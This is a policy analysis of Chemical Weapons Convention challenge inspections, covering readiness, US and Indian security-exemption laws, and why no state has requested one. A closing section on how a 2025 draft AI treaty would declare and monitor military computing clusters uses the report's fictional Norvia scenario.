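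In its report, the team states the facts it found and assesses how much access and cooperation Norvia gave. The Council then decides whether Norvia has violated the treaty, and it may recommend measures to the Conference. Velland and Norvia may both take part in this review. The inspection may well not produce a clear result. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies, such as records that did not match what was in the stores, and the Council would then have to decide what that pattern proved.

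### Practice inspections and readiness

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held trial challenge inspections. In May that year 28 experts met in Washington to talk through a larger one at a fictional 700-acre chemical complex owned by a hostile state. In the scenario, the Secretariat needed 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew there could each carry only ten passengers per flight for the first five days, and no charter aircraft was available. The OPCW also had no separate budget for the mission, so it would have had to cancel some routine inspections of industry. The organisers scripted these difficulties, so the exercise does not prove that a real mission would face them.

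More recent evidence suggests that travel would be a problem. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists arrangements that states are supposed to have made in advance. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry. The Secretariat had no usable information about inspectors' visas for 20 members, and another 29 gave visas valid for a year or less instead of the required two. It had received nothing from 107 members about the radio frequencies a team could use. Only 51 had given permanent clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft, although some others renewed theirs every year or had explained how to get one quickly.

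The Secretariat trains regularly for these inspections. In December 2024, 16 people attended a practical workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. In May 2025, 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practise reconnaissance and sampling with live chemical agents, in scenarios that included challenge inspections. Britain paid for 18 inspectors to take a course in diplomatic negotiation, which seems worthwhile because they would have to negotiate much of their access. The OPCW's update lists who trained and where but gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell how well the teams performed.

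Real missions have probably taught the inspectors more. The OPCW has sent teams at short notice to Syria, Britain, Germany, Ukraine and elsewhere. According to OPCW (2022), this experience led it to fix problems in its procedures and in getting teams into the field quickly. It has since concentrated on small, well-trained teams. But Britain, Germany and Ukraine had asked for help, so their officials had no reason to delay the inspectors at the airport. Inspectors must also normally leave after seven years, so the organisation loses their experience, although the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors since November 2024.

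## Have states created security exemptions in their own laws?

At least two states, the United States and India, have created security exemptions in their own laws. A 1998 American law lets the President refuse an international inspection on national-security grounds, and a 2000 Indian law gives the government a similar power over inspections of weapons plants. Neither law allows a government to withhold a declaration on security grounds, and the treaty doesn't either. A government that refused an inspection the treaty requires would still violate the treaty, but the OPCW could not force its way in.

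### The American refusal power

Section 307 of the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The section remains in the official copy of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, certified in November 2025.

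Section 307 covers both routine and challenge inspections, at both private and government sites. The President does not have to consult Congress or offer the inspectors an alternative, such as partial access. The Act also defines the United States to include all places under its jurisdiction or control, so the power probably extends to military bases abroad. According to Tucker, Cuba has accused the United States of violating the Convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay. If Cuba had requested an inspection there, the President could have relied on section 307 to refuse it.

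Under the section, a refusal must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", so using the power to hide nerve gas would violate this requirement. But the President alone judges whether an inspection is a threat, and the section gives nobody else a way to contest the decision.

No President has refused a challenge inspection, because no state has ever requested one. No refusal of a routine inspection under section 307 appears to be publicly known, but the Act does not require the President to announce one, so it is harder to be sure that none has occurred. The Act also does not list such refusals among the topics for the annual report to Congress, which include the number of inspections in the United States, the number of inspectors the government has barred, and any disruption of inspections in other countries.

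### Why the power does not reach declarations

Section 307 concerns requests to inspect, and the Act's reporting provisions contain no equivalent. Anyone in the United States who makes, uses or trades in the relevant chemicals must keep records and send the government the reports it needs for its declarations. Anyone who wilfully fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

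The Act exempts companies from some reporting on chemical rather than security grounds. Companies need not report mixtures containing less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. They also need not report certain by-products that go straight into a waste stream. The confidentiality rules protect trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests but still require the government to pass the information to the Technical Secretariat and other members as the treaty provides.

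The treaty itself requires states to declare their armed forces' chemical weapons, and nothing in the Act relaxes that duty. The United States was letting inspectors into its declared military sites before the Act passed. By late 1997 they were continuously monitoring weapons destruction at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and Tooele in Utah, and had visited sites in the American chemical defence programme, according to Amy Smithson's article *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology.

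### The Senate's conditions

The U.S. Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the Convention took effect (U.S. Senate, 1997). The vote was 74 to 26, seven votes more than the two-thirds majority the Constitution requires. Supporters and opponents had negotiated the conditions and agreed to drop five "killer" conditions that would have prevented ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

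None of the 28 conditions lets the President refuse an inspection. Condition 13 requires him to urgently seek a challenge inspection of another member if he finds persuasive evidence that it is violating the treaty in a way that threatens American security, with an exception to protect intelligence sources. Since 1998, American law has therefore required the President to seek such inspections abroad while allowing him to refuse them in the United States.

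Two of the conditions limit what inspectors can do in the United States, and Congress later wrote both into the Act. Condition 28 requires the government to get a search warrant if an owner withholds consent to an inspection, which the owner may do "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if the treaty opens the site to inspection and the OPCW chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government might have enough evidence to justify its suspicion but not enough to satisfy an American judge, or it might be unwilling to show a court its intelligence.

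The warrant rule is easier to reconcile with the treaty than section 307 is, because the treaty's rules on managed access take account of constitutional limits on searches. The warrant rule also matters less for military sites, because the government can consent to inspections there itself. The power to refuse inspections under section 307 is the larger obstacle at those sites.

The Act made Condition 18, which concerns samples, a flat rule. The U.S. Code still forbids anyone to send a sample collected in the United States to a laboratory outside U.S. territory. Inspectors carry their own analytical equipment and would seldom need outside help. But if their result were unclear, the OPCW would have to rely on laboratories in the country under suspicion, and other governments might not trust the answer.

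Condition 1 helps explain why these limits are in American law. The Senate disliked the treaty's ban on reservations, so it required the President to tell every other member that the Senate still claimed a constitutional right to attach them. The White House's *Certification with Respect to the Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1997) confirmed that he had done so. In another condition, the Senate urged American negotiators never to accept such a ban again. Because the Senate attached no reservation to this treaty, the remaining way to limit inspections was through domestic rules that other members had no chance to accept or reject.

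### Domestic law is no excuse

Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law to justify failing to carry out a treaty. Neither the United States nor India has ratified the convention, but governments and courts widely treat this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the convention.

When a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts generally follow the later one, and the Act was passed after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. A presidential refusal could therefore be lawful in American courts while still breaching the treaty under international law.

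Section 307 does not by itself put the United States in breach, because the President "may" refuse but can also comply. The ban on exporting samples gives him no such choice. If the Director-General wanted a foreign laboratory to test an American sample, the President could not agree unless Congress changed the law. The Director-General could avoid the conflict by choosing a laboratory in the United States, but the analysis would then lose the independence that made outside testing useful.

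If a government refuses entry, the OPCW's remedies are political. The Conference can suspend some of the state's rights, as it did with Syria in 2021, and can refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the United States, unlike India, has a veto.

### The argument over section 307

The refusal power and the sample ban were both added to the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The treaty's supporters wanted the legislation to pass but hoped to revise those clauses first. Both houses approved the refusal power in 1997, but the bill then failed over an unrelated House amendment, which gave supporters some time to seek changes. Congress enacted the legislation in October 1998 with both clauses intact.

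Smithson, writing before the Act passed, argued that the refusal power contradicted the United States' promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere on its territory. She also predicted that other countries would exploit the loophole when the United States asked to inspect them, or would keep samples away from foreign laboratories. This practical objection is hard to answer, because a government facing an American request under Condition 13 could cite section 307 as its model, and American diplomats would struggle to explain why only their country should have such a power.

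Defenders of the clauses wanted to protect military secrets and confidential business information from foreign inspectors. Keeping the clauses as a last resort is defensible, because managed access depends on negotiation under a deadline, and officials cannot know beforehand exactly what an experienced inspector will learn from a partly covered room. For a very few sites, a President might reasonably judge that any visit would reveal too much.

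Smithson replied that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already accepted the treaty's inspection rules because they thought its safeguards were adequate. The British trials support this view, since no building proved too sensitive for some form of access. Those trials were exercises in which a government tested its own sites without facing a real adversary. Still, they suggest that the President needs a power to refuse inspections much less than a power to limit them, which the treaty already gives him.

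### India and other countries

India followed within two years with *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*. Section 4 lets the government refuse an inspection of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests. All but two sections of the Act took effect in July 2005.

India's clause covers fewer sites than the American one. It would not allow a refusal at an air base or intelligence headquarters that had never housed a production facility. For those sites, the Act instructs India's National Authority to manage challenge inspections and negotiate managed access. But the clause allows refusal for a wider range of reasons, since it accepts economic interests and section 307 does not.

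Production facilities are a strange choice for such a power because the treaty gives inspectors some of their strongest rights there, including access as soon as a state has declared the plant. The Government of India's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, a schedule to the same Act, makes those rights part of Indian law, so an Indian court might have to decide which part of the Act prevails.

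States have now destroyed or converted the plants they declared. Apart from the converted plants, section 4 would therefore matter mainly if another state suspected India of hiding one, which is when a refusal would look worst.

India's law, like the American one, contains no security exception for declarations. Under Section 8, the National Authority must submit every declaration the treaty requires, including those on weapons and production facilities.

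The similarity between the two refusal clauses suggests that Indian officials knew the American one, but the bill's statement of purposes gives no reason for section 4. India is the clearest example of the imitation that critics predicted. One example is far from the general breakdown they feared, but no challenge inspection has yet given other governments a reason to claim the same right.

Many countries were slow to adopt a complete law to implement the treaty. In 2008 more than 100 of the 183 members had still not told the OPCW what they had done to implement it at home, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). A country without such a law has no written power to refuse inspections, but its officials may also lack the legal authority to take inspectors onto private land.

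### An exemption inside the agreement

In nuclear safeguards, the exemption is in the agreement itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places.

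The United States signed its own version of the Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. Article 1 excludes any case in which applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. Because the exclusion covers information, it applies to declarations as well as inspections. The United States decides which activities qualify.

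This exclusion weakens the nuclear system fairly little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA is not trying to prove that the country has no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted the protocol voluntarily, largely to persuade other countries to accept it and to show that American industry would bear similar burdens. Countries without nuclear weapons do not get the same exclusion, and the arrangement is openly unequal.

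| Exemption | What the government may do | Can it shorten a declaration? | What other states lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American refusal power | Refuse any inspection on security grounds | No | A way to check for undeclared sites, and to verify declared ones |
| American sample ban | Nothing extra; the law forbids exporting samples | No | Analysis by a laboratory outside the United States |
| Indian refusal power | Refuse inspection of a production facility on security or economic grounds | No | A way to check a suspected weapons plant |
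| American nuclear exclusion | Withhold sites and information of direct national security significance | Yes | Any assurance that the list is complete |

Karsk, the invented air base where Velland suspects Norvia is hiding mustard bombs, illustrates the difference. If Norvia copied section 307 and turned the inspectors away, Velland would not learn what was in the bunkers, but every member would know that Norvia had broken a rule. Velland's parliament might well pass the same law in response, and then neither country could count on inspecting the other. If the bombs existed, Norvia would still be violating the convention by not declaring them.

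Suppose the chemical treaty had contained the nuclear exclusion. Norvia could lawfully leave Karsk out of its declaration, whether the base held bombs or only radio equipment. Even if Velland proved that the base was missing from the list, that would not show that Norvia had done anything wrong. The exclusion would also hurt an honest Norvia, which could no longer use its declaration to show that it had nothing to hide.

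## Why has no state ever requested a challenge inspection?

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although governments have often accused one another of cheating. Accusers have probably seldom known of a site where inspectors could still expect to find proof, and they had less risky ways to respond. Fear of losing a vote in the OPCW's Executive Council is a much smaller reason.

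### The record so far

Tucker found that no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that still none had after 22 years. Trapp, a chemist, advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

Nothing public since then points to a request. In autumn 2026 Britain accused Russia of repeated violations and pressed Sudan for answers. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* does not mention a challenge inspection, and neither does Britain's speech to the Conference a month later. A secret request is unlikely, because all 41 members of the Council would receive it.

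By 2019 states had not used the treaty's formal procedure for investigating chemical attacks either. The UN Secretary-General ran the 2013 investigation of the Ghouta attack in Syria, with help from OPCW inspectors. Governments were therefore reluctant to use either of the treaty's emergency procedures, even the one an attacked state can start on its own territory.

Part of the reason is that OPCW members were used to handling problems cooperatively. For about 15 years the Council made nearly all its decisions by consensus and put off those it could not agree on, a habit some observers called a "culture of deferral". The OPCW also avoided the term "non-compliance". Almost a third of initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, and the Technical Secretariat responded with reminders, visits and technical help. Trapp thinks this cooperative approach worked reasonably well, if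 sometimes slowly. A state that requested a challenge inspection would have had to depart from this approach and publicly accuse another member of cheating.

### Iran and the fear of exposing sources

In 2000 the United States said that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent, some of it already in weapons (Greengarden, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Iran denied this, and the United States never requested a challenge inspection.

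Tucker suspected that American officials did not want to reveal the intelligence behind the accusation against Iran. Iran was on the Council in 2002, so it would have received the American evidence along with the request and could have looked for the source. Condition 13, the Senate's rule on seeking inspections abroad, makes an exception to protect such intelligence.

The fear that Iran would clean up before inspectors arrived explains little in this case. If Iran had 3,000 tonnes of agent, moving it would have taken 150 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, and American satellites could have watched for them. A bigger risk for the United States was that its figure was wrong. By 2018 its main complaint was about shells that Iran had allegedly sent to Libya in the 1980s, and no inspection has confirmed a stock of the size claimed in 2000. American officials may have been as reluctant to let inspectors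 test doubtful intelligence as they were to reveal it.

Tucker also expected that fear of a retaliatory inspection would influence any decision to request one. The United States was vulnerable at Guantanamo Bay, which Cuba could have asked to inspect in return. The President could have refused under section 307, but that would have looked bad while he was demanding access to Iran.

A requesting state could also expect a dispute over procedure. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must try every form of consultation before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports its position. In an earlier draft, states "shall make every effort" to settle doubts among themselves. The negotiators weakened this to "should, whenever possible".

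American officials defended the procedure in public despite these risks. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the best way to resolve a concern. He rejected the view that requesting one was an abuse of political power, but the United States still did not do so.

Accusations against Iran have since changed, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026). In July 2025 an Israeli diplomat told the OPCW's Council that Iran had spent two decades developing weapons based on pharmaceuticals, mainly anaesthetics that act on the central nervous system. He said Israel had bombed one of the sites, the Shahid Meisami Research Complex, in June. Stricker, who writes for the Washington think tank FDD, relies mostly on American and Israeli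 assessments, which no international inspection has confirmed.

The United States could have requested an inspection of the complex, but Israel could not, because it has not ratified the treaty. Once Israel had bombed the site, there was no longer a reason to keep its location secret, but the attack may also have destroyed the evidence. When that happens, other governments have only the attacker's word for what was inside. Stricker suggests that Israel consider joining the treaty so that it can press its case at the OPCW. She also says that Israel and the United States may need to bomb Iran's chemical weapons sites again.

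### Syria after the Douma attack

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They aimed 76 of the missiles at Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argued that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He quotes Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at Green Cross International, who asked why a government with enough intelligence to bomb the sites had not requested one.

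Several of the usual explanations do not fit this case. The three governments were plainly not worried about offending Assad, and they revealed which sites they suspected when they bombed them. The need for speed does not explain their choice either. If they had requested an inspection on 8 April and Syria had met the treaty's deadlines, inspectors could have entered Barzah by about 14 April, the day of the strikes.

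The Council was also unlikely to stop a request. That would have taken 31 of its 41 members, and Greengarden counted 12 members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes. States could get an inspection even more easily under a Council decision of September 2013, which required the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The Council had no power to stop these inspections, yet no state had asked for one by 2019. This is strong evidence that fear of losing the vote did not hold governments back.

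They had better reason to worry about a later vote. After a challenge inspection, the Council must decide whether the state has broken the treaty, and that decision takes 28 votes. In November 2017 it could not agree on the sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun, even though investigators from the UN and the OPCW had blamed Syria. Russia and Iran sponsored a draft decision that questioned the investigation, while the United States and three other countries sponsored one that accepted it. An inspection report on Barzah might well have led to the same deadlock.

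Barzah also shows the risk that a clean result will help a violator. The Council had ordered inspections there twice a year from November 2016. In November 2017 inspectors found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and saw nothing that broke the treaty. After the missile strikes, scientists from the centre told journalists that they had been making medicines, and Syria could cite the OPCW's results to support this claim. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, had warned in 2017 that if an OPCW team found nothing in Syria, this would give Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts".

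Greengarden replies that the treaty does not limit how often a state may request an inspection, so a state could request another if the first found nothing. He is legally right, but after two or three unsuccessful searches, other governments would begin to suspect harassment.

His argument about notice is stronger. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW told Syria to expect the first visit to Barzah ten days later. Syria postponed it on security grounds, and the team did not get in until 25 February. Even then it did not inspect every area. Under the challenge rules, Syria would have had about five days between notice and access, with a record of vehicles leaving the site during the later part of that time. Concern about a clean-up was therefore a reason to prefer a challenge inspection to the visits already taking place.

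It is less clear what a challenge inspection would have found. Greengarden suspected that Barzah held chlorine for weapons, but Syria could have limited sample analysis to scheduled chemicals, which do not include chlorine. Inspectors might have seen cylinders, but a research centre could probably have explained them. Barzah may also have been the wrong place to look. The undeclared munitions that inspectors found in May 2026 were elsewhere, and in 2018 American officials already believed that Assad had spread his stock far beyond the three bombed sites.

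The simplest explanation for the missiles is that the three governments thought they already knew what Syria had done. They wanted to punish Assad and discourage further attacks, and an inspection would have done neither directly. According to Trapp, states in general were also reluctant to request an inspection in Syria because they feared that a formal investigation that went badly would damage the procedure itself. Assad could, for example, have refused to let the team leave the airport. Greengarden accepts that such a refusal would have weakened challenge inspections in future.

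He proposed a joint request by several countries, so that Syria could not single out one of them for retaliation. This would have spread the political burden. He also expected the Council to block any retaliatory request as frivolous, but that is doubtful, because the high threshold for blocking a request would have protected Syria's too.

### What states used instead

Governments and the OPCW responded to the Syrian attacks with new bodies, most of which needed Syria's cooperation.

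| Method | Who starts it | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | The Director-General, with Syria's agreement | Whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon in Syria | Cannot say who was responsible |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, from 2015 | The UN Security Council | Who was responsible for attacks in Syria | Needed the Security Council to renew it, and Russia vetoed this |
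| Investigation and Identification Team, after a 2018 decision | The Conference, by majority vote | Facts that help to identify those responsible in Syria | Leaves the verdict and any penalty to governments |
| Technical assistance visit | A state that believes it has been attacked | Which chemical was involved, among other things | Covers only what that state can show the team |
| Challenge inspection | Any State Party | Whether a named site is involved in a violation | Never used |

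The Fact-Finding Mission showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of relying on consent. The OPCW sent it to Syria within five days of the attack on Douma, but explosives and a hostile crowd helped keep it out of the town until almost a week after it reached the country. It eventually concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. Russia and Syria then disputed its choice of witnesses and laboratories, its account of how the gas cylinders had landed, and its procedures.

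Trapp traces such disputes partly to how the Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission. States had spent years negotiating the rules for challenge inspections but never negotiated terms of reference for the mission. Its work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and members had not agreed on a standard of proof. A challenge inspection would have followed rules that Syria accepted when it joined the treaty. Syria could still have disputed the findings, but it would have been harder to dismiss the procedure as improvised.

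The Investigation and Identification Team replaced the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which states had failed to renew. Britain led the call for the new team, and in June 2018 a special session of the Conference approved it by 82 votes to 24. Opponents said the majority had in effect amended the treaty. The team cannot try anyone, but it gathers evidence about who carried out known attacks and can pass this to a UN body that helps national prosecutors.

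A technical assistance visit is the least confrontational method, because the state that invites the inspectors is the supposed victim. Laboratories in other member states analyse the samples, so the results carry more weight than that state's own analysis would. But inspectors on such a visit cannot search the suspect's territory. None of these methods gives the OPCW access to an undeclared site against the wishes of the government that controls it.

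### Russia and the missing site

After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the nerve agent. It also demanded an explanation from Russia, but according to Trapp it did not follow the treaty's clarification procedure. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but did not formally raise it at the OPCW as a violation. Formal questions to Russia came later, after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020 and again after his death, and Russia replied without admitting anything.

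Britain would have found it very hard to use a challenge inspection. A request must name a site, and identifying a poison does not show which laboratory made it. Even at the right laboratory, staff could have removed the agent before inspectors arrived, and Russia could have barred tests for Novichok agents, which were not yet on the treaty's schedules. Britain thinks it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny in 2024 with the toxin epibatidine, which is not on the schedules either.

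Russia would then have presented a clean result as proof of innocence. This risk was greater with Russia than with the other three countries accused in these cases. Fear of retaliation probably mattered less. Russia could have asked to inspect a British defence laboratory in return, but Britain's trial inspections had suggested that it could protect its secrets during a visit.

Western governments had other ways to penalise suspects. In January 2018 France launched a partnership whose members publish the names of people and organisations under sanctions for involvement in chemical attacks. By August 2019 it had 41 members. Governments can impose sanctions without the OPCW's agreement or access to a Russian site, but sanctions do not produce an independent finding for the accused to answer.

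Inspecting a Russian depot would have done little to prove Ukraine's accusation about riot control agents, because Russia may lawfully keep such agents for its police. The useful evidence is on Ukrainian territory, where Ukraine can invite the OPCW. The 2018 decision also allows the Secretariat to help a state identify those responsible. The UK government welcomed the Secretariat's commitment to give Ukraine this help in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

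### Sudan and the wait for a national investigation

In March 2026 Britain told the Council that Sudan must release the findings of its investigation into reported chemical attacks "without further delay". In October it asked Sudan to complete the investigation and share the results. By November, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain was particularly concerned about reports of more systematic use, but it still asked only for the same investigation. The three African states that questioned Sudan through the Council in 2025 had received replies that did not settle the matter.

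The OPCW cannot easily investigate such allegations without Sudan's help. A state normally starts an investigation of alleged use by reporting that it has been attacked. If Sudan's own forces were responsible, its government would have to invite an investigation of itself. Another member state could bypass the government only by requesting a challenge inspection, which can cover an alleged attack as well as a suspected depot.

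Britain has not said publicly why it prefers to wait, but cost and danger are likely reasons. Asking Sudan to investigate itself costs other governments almost nothing, while an inspection would send inspectors into a country at war at a time when the OPCW was short of money.

Delay may badly weaken the investigation, depending on the chemical. Chlorine disperses quickly and leaves little evidence, although inspectors can sometimes find traces in wood or concrete. Sarin and mustard can last much longer. A forensic team found traces of both in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it. If the attacks in Sudan involved chlorine, months of waiting could make the allegation impossible to prove or disprove.

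### Does the threat still deter anyone?

Challenge inspections may work as a threat. A government that knows any building may be searched has a reason not to hide weapons, so nobody needs to request an inspection. Alternatively, the procedure may have lapsed through disuse, so that governments no longer expect to face it. Either explanation would account for the lack of requests, so that lack alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

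Some armed forces still take the possibility of a challenge inspection seriously. Greengarden cites a report of a 2019 treaty exercise at Joint Base Charleston, an American military base. This is modest evidence for deterrence, because honest governments also prepare for inspections to protect unrelated secrets. Many members have not even designated a point of entry for inspectors, which is evidence against deterrence, since their governments presumably do not expect an inspection.

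The threat of a challenge inspection did not stop the worst known offenders. Gaddafi and Assad both hid munitions after joining the treaty, and Assad went on using chemical weapons. We can't tell from these failures how many other governments the threat deterred, because a government that decides not to cheat has no hidden weapons to find.

The claim that the procedure has lapsed is also too strong, because states have taken up a neglected power before. In 2019 Trapp noted that they had never used Article XII, which allows the Conference to penalise a violator. Two years later the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights. The comparison is imperfect because that decision needed only enough votes, whereas a challenge inspection also needs the accused state to let inspectors in.

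Better evidence may come from the archives of fallen governments, such as the documents that Syria says it has handed to the OPCW. These could show whether the threat of a challenge inspection led Assad's officials to move weapons or limit production. If the officials never planned for an inspection, the threat had no effect on them. The deterrence reading would also gain support if one government privately threatened to request an inspection and another then corrected its declaration, but outsiders might never hear of it.

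A request for a challenge inspection would be the clearest test of whether the procedure still works. The procedure would have little force left if the inspected state refused entry and other governments did nothing, but it would still be useful if the state let the inspectors in or was penalized for refusing. The evidence so far suggests that the procedure is a weak deterrent that states could still revive.

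### Setting a precedent

Some officials and analysts were already warning in 2002 that challenge inspections would lose credibility unless a state requested one soon. Tucker argued that the longer states waited, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof the requesting state would need. He also wanted the first inspection to be well prepared, because it would influence all later ones and perhaps inspections under nuclear and biological treaties. A government that waits for an ideal case therefore lets the procedure weaken further, but it may discredit the procedure if it acts on a poor one.

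Greengarden's joint request against Syria was an attempt to set the precedent in a serious case. A low-stakes request would be safer. For example, two friendly states could use one to settle whether an old laboratory counts as a development site that its owner should have declared. Members have interpreted that rule differently, so one state could raise a real doubt without implying bad faith. The doubt must be real because the treaty allows challenge inspections only to resolve questions about possible violations and tells states to avoid unfounded requests. A friendly inspection without such a question would be another exercise.

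Syria could also be the first case, because its present government wants inspectors to resolve the many open questions about Assad's programme. It already admits them voluntarily, though not always quickly. In August 2025, former experts from the programme told the OPCW about a location with undeclared items, but inspectors could not visit until Syria sent the necessary security information on 4 January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). A challenge request would have set firm deadlines, but it would not have made the location safer, and Syria's new leaders might resent a formal accusation while they were cooperating. The inspectors would gain practice in a real case, but they would still have no experience of a government that wanted to keep them out.

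## How do AI treaty proposals treat military computing clusters?

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty requires states to declare military computing clusters along with all others, but allows inspectors less physical access to the sensitive ones. Most other proposals regulate chips and data centres without a separate rule for armed forces. The European rules on AI and data centres that governments have already adopted exclude defence.

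### What the 2025 draft would make states declare

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, published the draft in November 2025. The institute expects that AI far more capable than people would threaten human extinction, and the researchers wrote the draft to stop anyone from building such AI. They offer the text as an example that governments could negotiate from, call its numbers best guesses, and accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

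Article V of the AI draft requires each state to ensure that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction is in a declared facility. It does not mention ownership and contains no national-security exemption, so it applies to an army's cluster as it does to a company's. The article refers only to jurisdiction, whereas the CWC also covers places under a state's control and weapons that the state owns elsewhere. It is therefore unclear who would have to declare a cluster on a military base abroad.

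The draft covers a cluster based on what its chips could do, regardless of how the owner uses them. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one task. The draft's examples include "every supercomputer", so a defence ministry would probably have to declare a machine it uses only to forecast the weather or simulate nuclear explosions.

Each state must send a register of its clusters to a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. A state must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, except in an emergency. A broken chip counts as working until the body certifies its destruction.

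Suppose the secret signals building at Karsk, the fictional Norvian air base, contains 200 H100 chips that transcribe intercepted calls. The draft would require Norvia to register them, even though it has never used them for training. By the draft's arithmetic, the chips could do enough training in about 14 hours to need approval, and enough in about two months to reach the level the draft bans.

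Norvia might also have to move its chips. In an appendix on finding and consolidating chips, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to be moved into larger monitored facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. They make no exception for military clusters. An intelligence agency would probably object more to sending its intercepts to a shared facility than to reporting how many chips it has.

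The same appendix allows up to two years to register the smallest clusters, much longer than the 120 days in Article V. The extra time matters mostly for small firms and private owners, because the authorities have to find them first. A government should already know what its armed forces own, although a secret programme might not appear in the records of the office that compiles the register.

Article X forbids the technical body to withhold anything from the United States and China, so both would receive every register in full. No other member has that right, whereas under the CWC every member does. Norvia would therefore reveal its chips to both countries without learning what either had declared.

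The declared locations could also help an attacker. Scher and colleagues intend this, arguing that concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Article XII allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb clusters as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence. A defence ministry would thus be declaring a site that the agreement could make a lawful target.

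### Lighter access for sensitive sites

Article VII requires continuous checks on how the chips in declared clusters are used. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices that can switch chips off remotely. Paragraph 5 lets the technical body vary these methods according to how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during those visits.

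The notes on this provision list militaries and intelligence agencies as its likely users, since they may not want anyone to monitor their data centres. The notes still require someone to verify that these sites are not developing dangerous AI. They also include the caveat that different treatment could weaken support for the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

Lighter access would be hardest to arrange in the first few years. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. They estimate that chips with sufficiently secure built-in monitoring are two to five years away. Until then, they expect that verification will require people on site unless the chips stay off. Article VII requires the owner to switch off any hardware that the technical body cannot verify well enough. If Norvia refused to let inspectors into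 the signals building during those years, it would probably have to shut down the 200 chips.

The rules for training have no equivalent of paragraph 5. Under Article IV, a state planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must first show the technical body the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. According to the notes on this article, some of the data is expected to be classified and would be protected by supervised access, logs of who has seen what, and a ban on inspectors taking data away.

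Under the draft treaty, if the American army wanted to train a medium-sized model on secret satellite images, a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run. The technical body could also ask for a copy of the finished model. The draft allows exemptions for activities that the technical body's head considers safe, and gives medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples. The draft doesn't rule out exempting a military project, but either superpower could veto the exemption.

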